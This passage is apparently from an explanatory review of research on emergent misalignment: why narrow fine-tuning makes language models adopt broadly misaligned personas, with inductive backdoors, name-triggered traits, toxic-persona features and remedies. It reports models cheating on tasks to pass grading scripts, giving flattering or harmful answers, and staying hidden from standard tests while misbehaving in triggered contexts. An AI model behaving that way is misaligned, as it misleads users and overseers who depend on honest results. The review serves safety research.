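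There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning on bad advice has broad effects, though not always. The evidence that the code's implied purpose matters is weaker, at least for models smaller than GPT-4o.

### Harmless examples with broad effects

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) showed that harmless training examples can also make a model generalise too far. One of its experiments, described in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* that have since fallen out of use. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects, although it could have fitted the examples equally well by using old names for birds and changing nothing else. In another experiment, training on just 90 harmless examples that together implied a particular persona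 made the model adopt it.

OpenAI met a similar problem in a product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. Goblins then began to appear more widely in answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. By these figures, there were about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response under that personality as elsewhere, but a third of all mentions came from elsewhere.

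Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit spreads in this way. They trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, including goblin mentions, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Behaviours learned under prompts that moved it further tended to stay narrower. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

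Zhao and colleagues then changed this distance by training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they next taught it to flatter users under the playful prompt, the flattery spread much further to other prompts. The gap between its rate under the playful prompt and its average rate under others fell from 26.0 percentage points to 5.6. They conclude that training near the default state changes a persona that all contexts share. This intervention is stronger evidence for that conclusion than the correlations alone.

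### Is the broad solution simpler?

A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to distinguish medical questions from all others, so the rule of giving bad advice about everything may have a shorter description. Anna Soligo and colleagues tested a related idea in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They got a model to give bad advice only on the training subject by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects, which shows that the model could represent the narrow rule.

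In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the comparison: the broad solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. An efficient solution achieves a low training loss with a small change to the weights, measured by their norm. A stable one keeps its loss low when the weights are slightly disturbed.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 attempts to find a narrow solution by varying the learning rate while training one model on risky financial advice. None made the model behave clearly better on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. The experiments covered only one model and one training subject, and the different runs may all have ended near the same solution.

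A preference for small weights can also favour a narrow solution, as it does in a simple model given by Clarke and colleagues. In an experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German. The number-writing task and the name Michael always occurred together, so either could explain any trace of the German instruction in the numbers.

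Their model is ridge regression, which fits a linear rule with a penalty on the squared weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that this penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior over the weights. A large feature needs only a small weight to have a given effect, so the penalty favours large features. If the task feature is √30, or about 5.5, times as large as the name feature, the smallest weights that fit the data give the task 30/31 of the credit and the name 1/31. Ordinary conversation may include the name but not the task, so almost none of the trait appears there.

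Adding lists that the original model wrote for other users breaks the tie, because these contain the task without the trait. With m lists for Michael and n for others, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation with Michael is

1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + n)).

The values a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages giving credit to the task and the name, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and m = 5,000, the share is 3% when n = 0 and 76% when n = 100,000. In the experiment, the trained copy never answered Michael in German when there were no extra lists, but did so 72.0% of the time when there were 100,000. Clarke and colleagues chose a and c for illustration, so the agreement supports the general shape of the formula but not its exact values.

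The same thing happened in other settings. In each row of the table, a special cue accompanied the trait in training, and the last two columns show how often the trait appeared on test inputs with that cue.

| Training examples | Trait | Without contrasting examples | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| number lists from a model told to use German | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| archaic bird names | nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
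| cheating on tasks, under an instruction to pass the grading script | misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | other digits labelled 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The last row comes from a small image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to language models. In all four cases, the original examples were ambiguous, and other data was needed to show which cue mattered.

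This suggests a more limited role for simplicity. A preference for small weights favours whichever feature the network already represents strongly. If bad medical advice strongly activates a general feature for harmful behaviour, amplifying that feature may fit the examples with the smallest weights. If the training task has a stronger feature of its own, a narrow solution may need smaller weights. Earlier training determines which features are strong, so the same preference can lead to either solution.

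### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for such general features in GPT-4o. They recorded the model's internal activity while it read pretraining text, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into separate features. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, and strengthened each one to see what it did.

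The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona", responded in ordinary text mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The proposed explanation is that a disreputable character is more likely to give bad advice, so amplifying that character reduces the training loss. But the character also has other habits, which then appear in answers on unrelated subjects.

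Rewarding a model for incorrect answers produced the same broad effect in reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A single score contains little information about how to behave on other subjects, so the result supports the view that the model already had a compact representation of bad behaviour.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to assistants in general. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. Anthropic, in *Persona selection model*, says it is unsure how complete this explanation is. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that the fine-tuning that causes misalignment weakens some features as well as strengthening a bad character, and that strengthening some of the weakened features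 can restore good behaviour.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before harmful fine-tuning. He or she ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, first with the speaker described as reckless and then as careful. The difference in internal activity gave similar directions in four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

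These are strong causal results for one model, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment didn't show how to keep the narrow lesson without the broad one. The model had also already been trained as an assistant before the experiment, so the results can't show that the structure came from pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI behaviour. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse. Later assistant training weakened these effects without removing them. This shows that pretraining can affect how an assistant behaves, but it doesn't show that the same text determines how far the assistant generalises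 from narrow fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues found a more direct but weaker connection to fine-tuning. On their two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness of a pretrained model's answers correlated with the harmlessness of the fine-tuned model's answers at about 0.3 on average. Internal activity before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. The training data must account for some of the rest, because different data sets made the same starting model misaligned on different questions.

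### Distance from the training examples

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the change is less general than the persona explanation implies. They represented each prompt by the original model's internal activity and measured how far this was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts further from the training data received less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set, using the layer with the strongest correlation in each case. Many other layers showed the same pattern.

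This over-generalisation resembles the nearest-neighbour assumption, applied to distances in an embedding. A question that people would consider unrelated to the training examples can still be close to them in the model's representation. For example, requests for advice may be close together even when their subjects differ.

Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in different formats, for example by turning a medical question and its answer into a programming exercise. The code versions reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across their comparisons. This may help explain why insecure code has broad effects less reliably than bad advice. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also finds that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure.

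They also compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. The instructed models' harmful answers had no consistent relationship to distance, with an average correlation of −0.08. The fine-tuned models did not all share one direction of misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%.

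These results are compatible with a loose version of the persona explanation, in which training strengthens several characters and prompts similar to the training data bring them out most. They are hard to reconcile with a single evil persona that takes over whatever the prompt. Domingues and colleagues point out that it is difficult to choose between the rival explanations because researchers have tested them on different models and data.

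### What the optimiser contributes

Most training settings seem to affect how strongly a model learns a behaviour more than how far the behaviour spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and compared the rate of unsafe answers inside and outside the training subject. They converted each rate to a position on a normal curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% became about −1, 0 and 1. For each pair of subjects, the converted results from all five models lay close to one straight line.

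Changing the learning rate, training time or weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, mostly moved a model along this line. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, changing the weight decay or the LoRA rank altered the slope by at most 0.13. If broad misalignment depended mainly on an explicit penalty for large weights, one might expect weight decay to have a larger effect. The optimiser could still be implicitly biased towards small weights, as gradient descent is on linear classifiers.

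The choice of weights to train mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if they changed only the last three. Suppose both models give unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of repair questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the repair rate rises to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. Excessive flattery spread nearly completely whichever of these layers they changed.

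All these runs used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so they don't compare optimisers. Clarke and colleagues compared them in two experiments. In the first, models trained on number lists with AdamW learned to answer Michael in German, but models trained with plain SGD never did. In the second, which used the bird names, SGD produced the nineteenth-century persona, but the persona no longer depended on the user's name. The optimiser can therefore affect both whether a model learns a trait and which cue controls it. The models were small, and nobody has shown that the difference follows from the norms that the two optimisers favour on linear classifiers.

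### Remedies

Further training on good examples seemed at first to undo the misalignment easily. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then for 35 small steps on correct code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, even though the subject was different.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that such recoveries can be misleading. In their first experiments on financial advice, about 40 good examples seemed to realign a model and protect it against another round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

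Mixing good examples with bad ones during training can also help prevent misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that such mixtures can leave a model well behaved on standard tests but misaligned in contexts that resemble the bad examples. It found the same problem after later training on good examples and after inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts to make the model associate the behaviour with the request.

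In the third row of the table above, for example, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time when instructed to pass the grading script. Under an ordinary assistant instruction, its rate was 4.5%, close to the original model's, because the good examples had taught it to misbehave mainly when told to pass the script.

A more direct remedy is to penalise the model for changing behaviour that the user wants to keep. Zhao and colleagues did this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses differ from the old model's. They applied the penalty during reinforcement learning on tasks where the model could earn rewards by cheating. Without it, the model cheated 42% to 55% of the time, depending on the system prompt. With it, the model cheated at most 0.2% of the time under every prompt they tested, and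 still became more accurate. The user has to choose which behaviour the penalty protects, so the narrower result depends on information that the fine-tuning examples don't contain.
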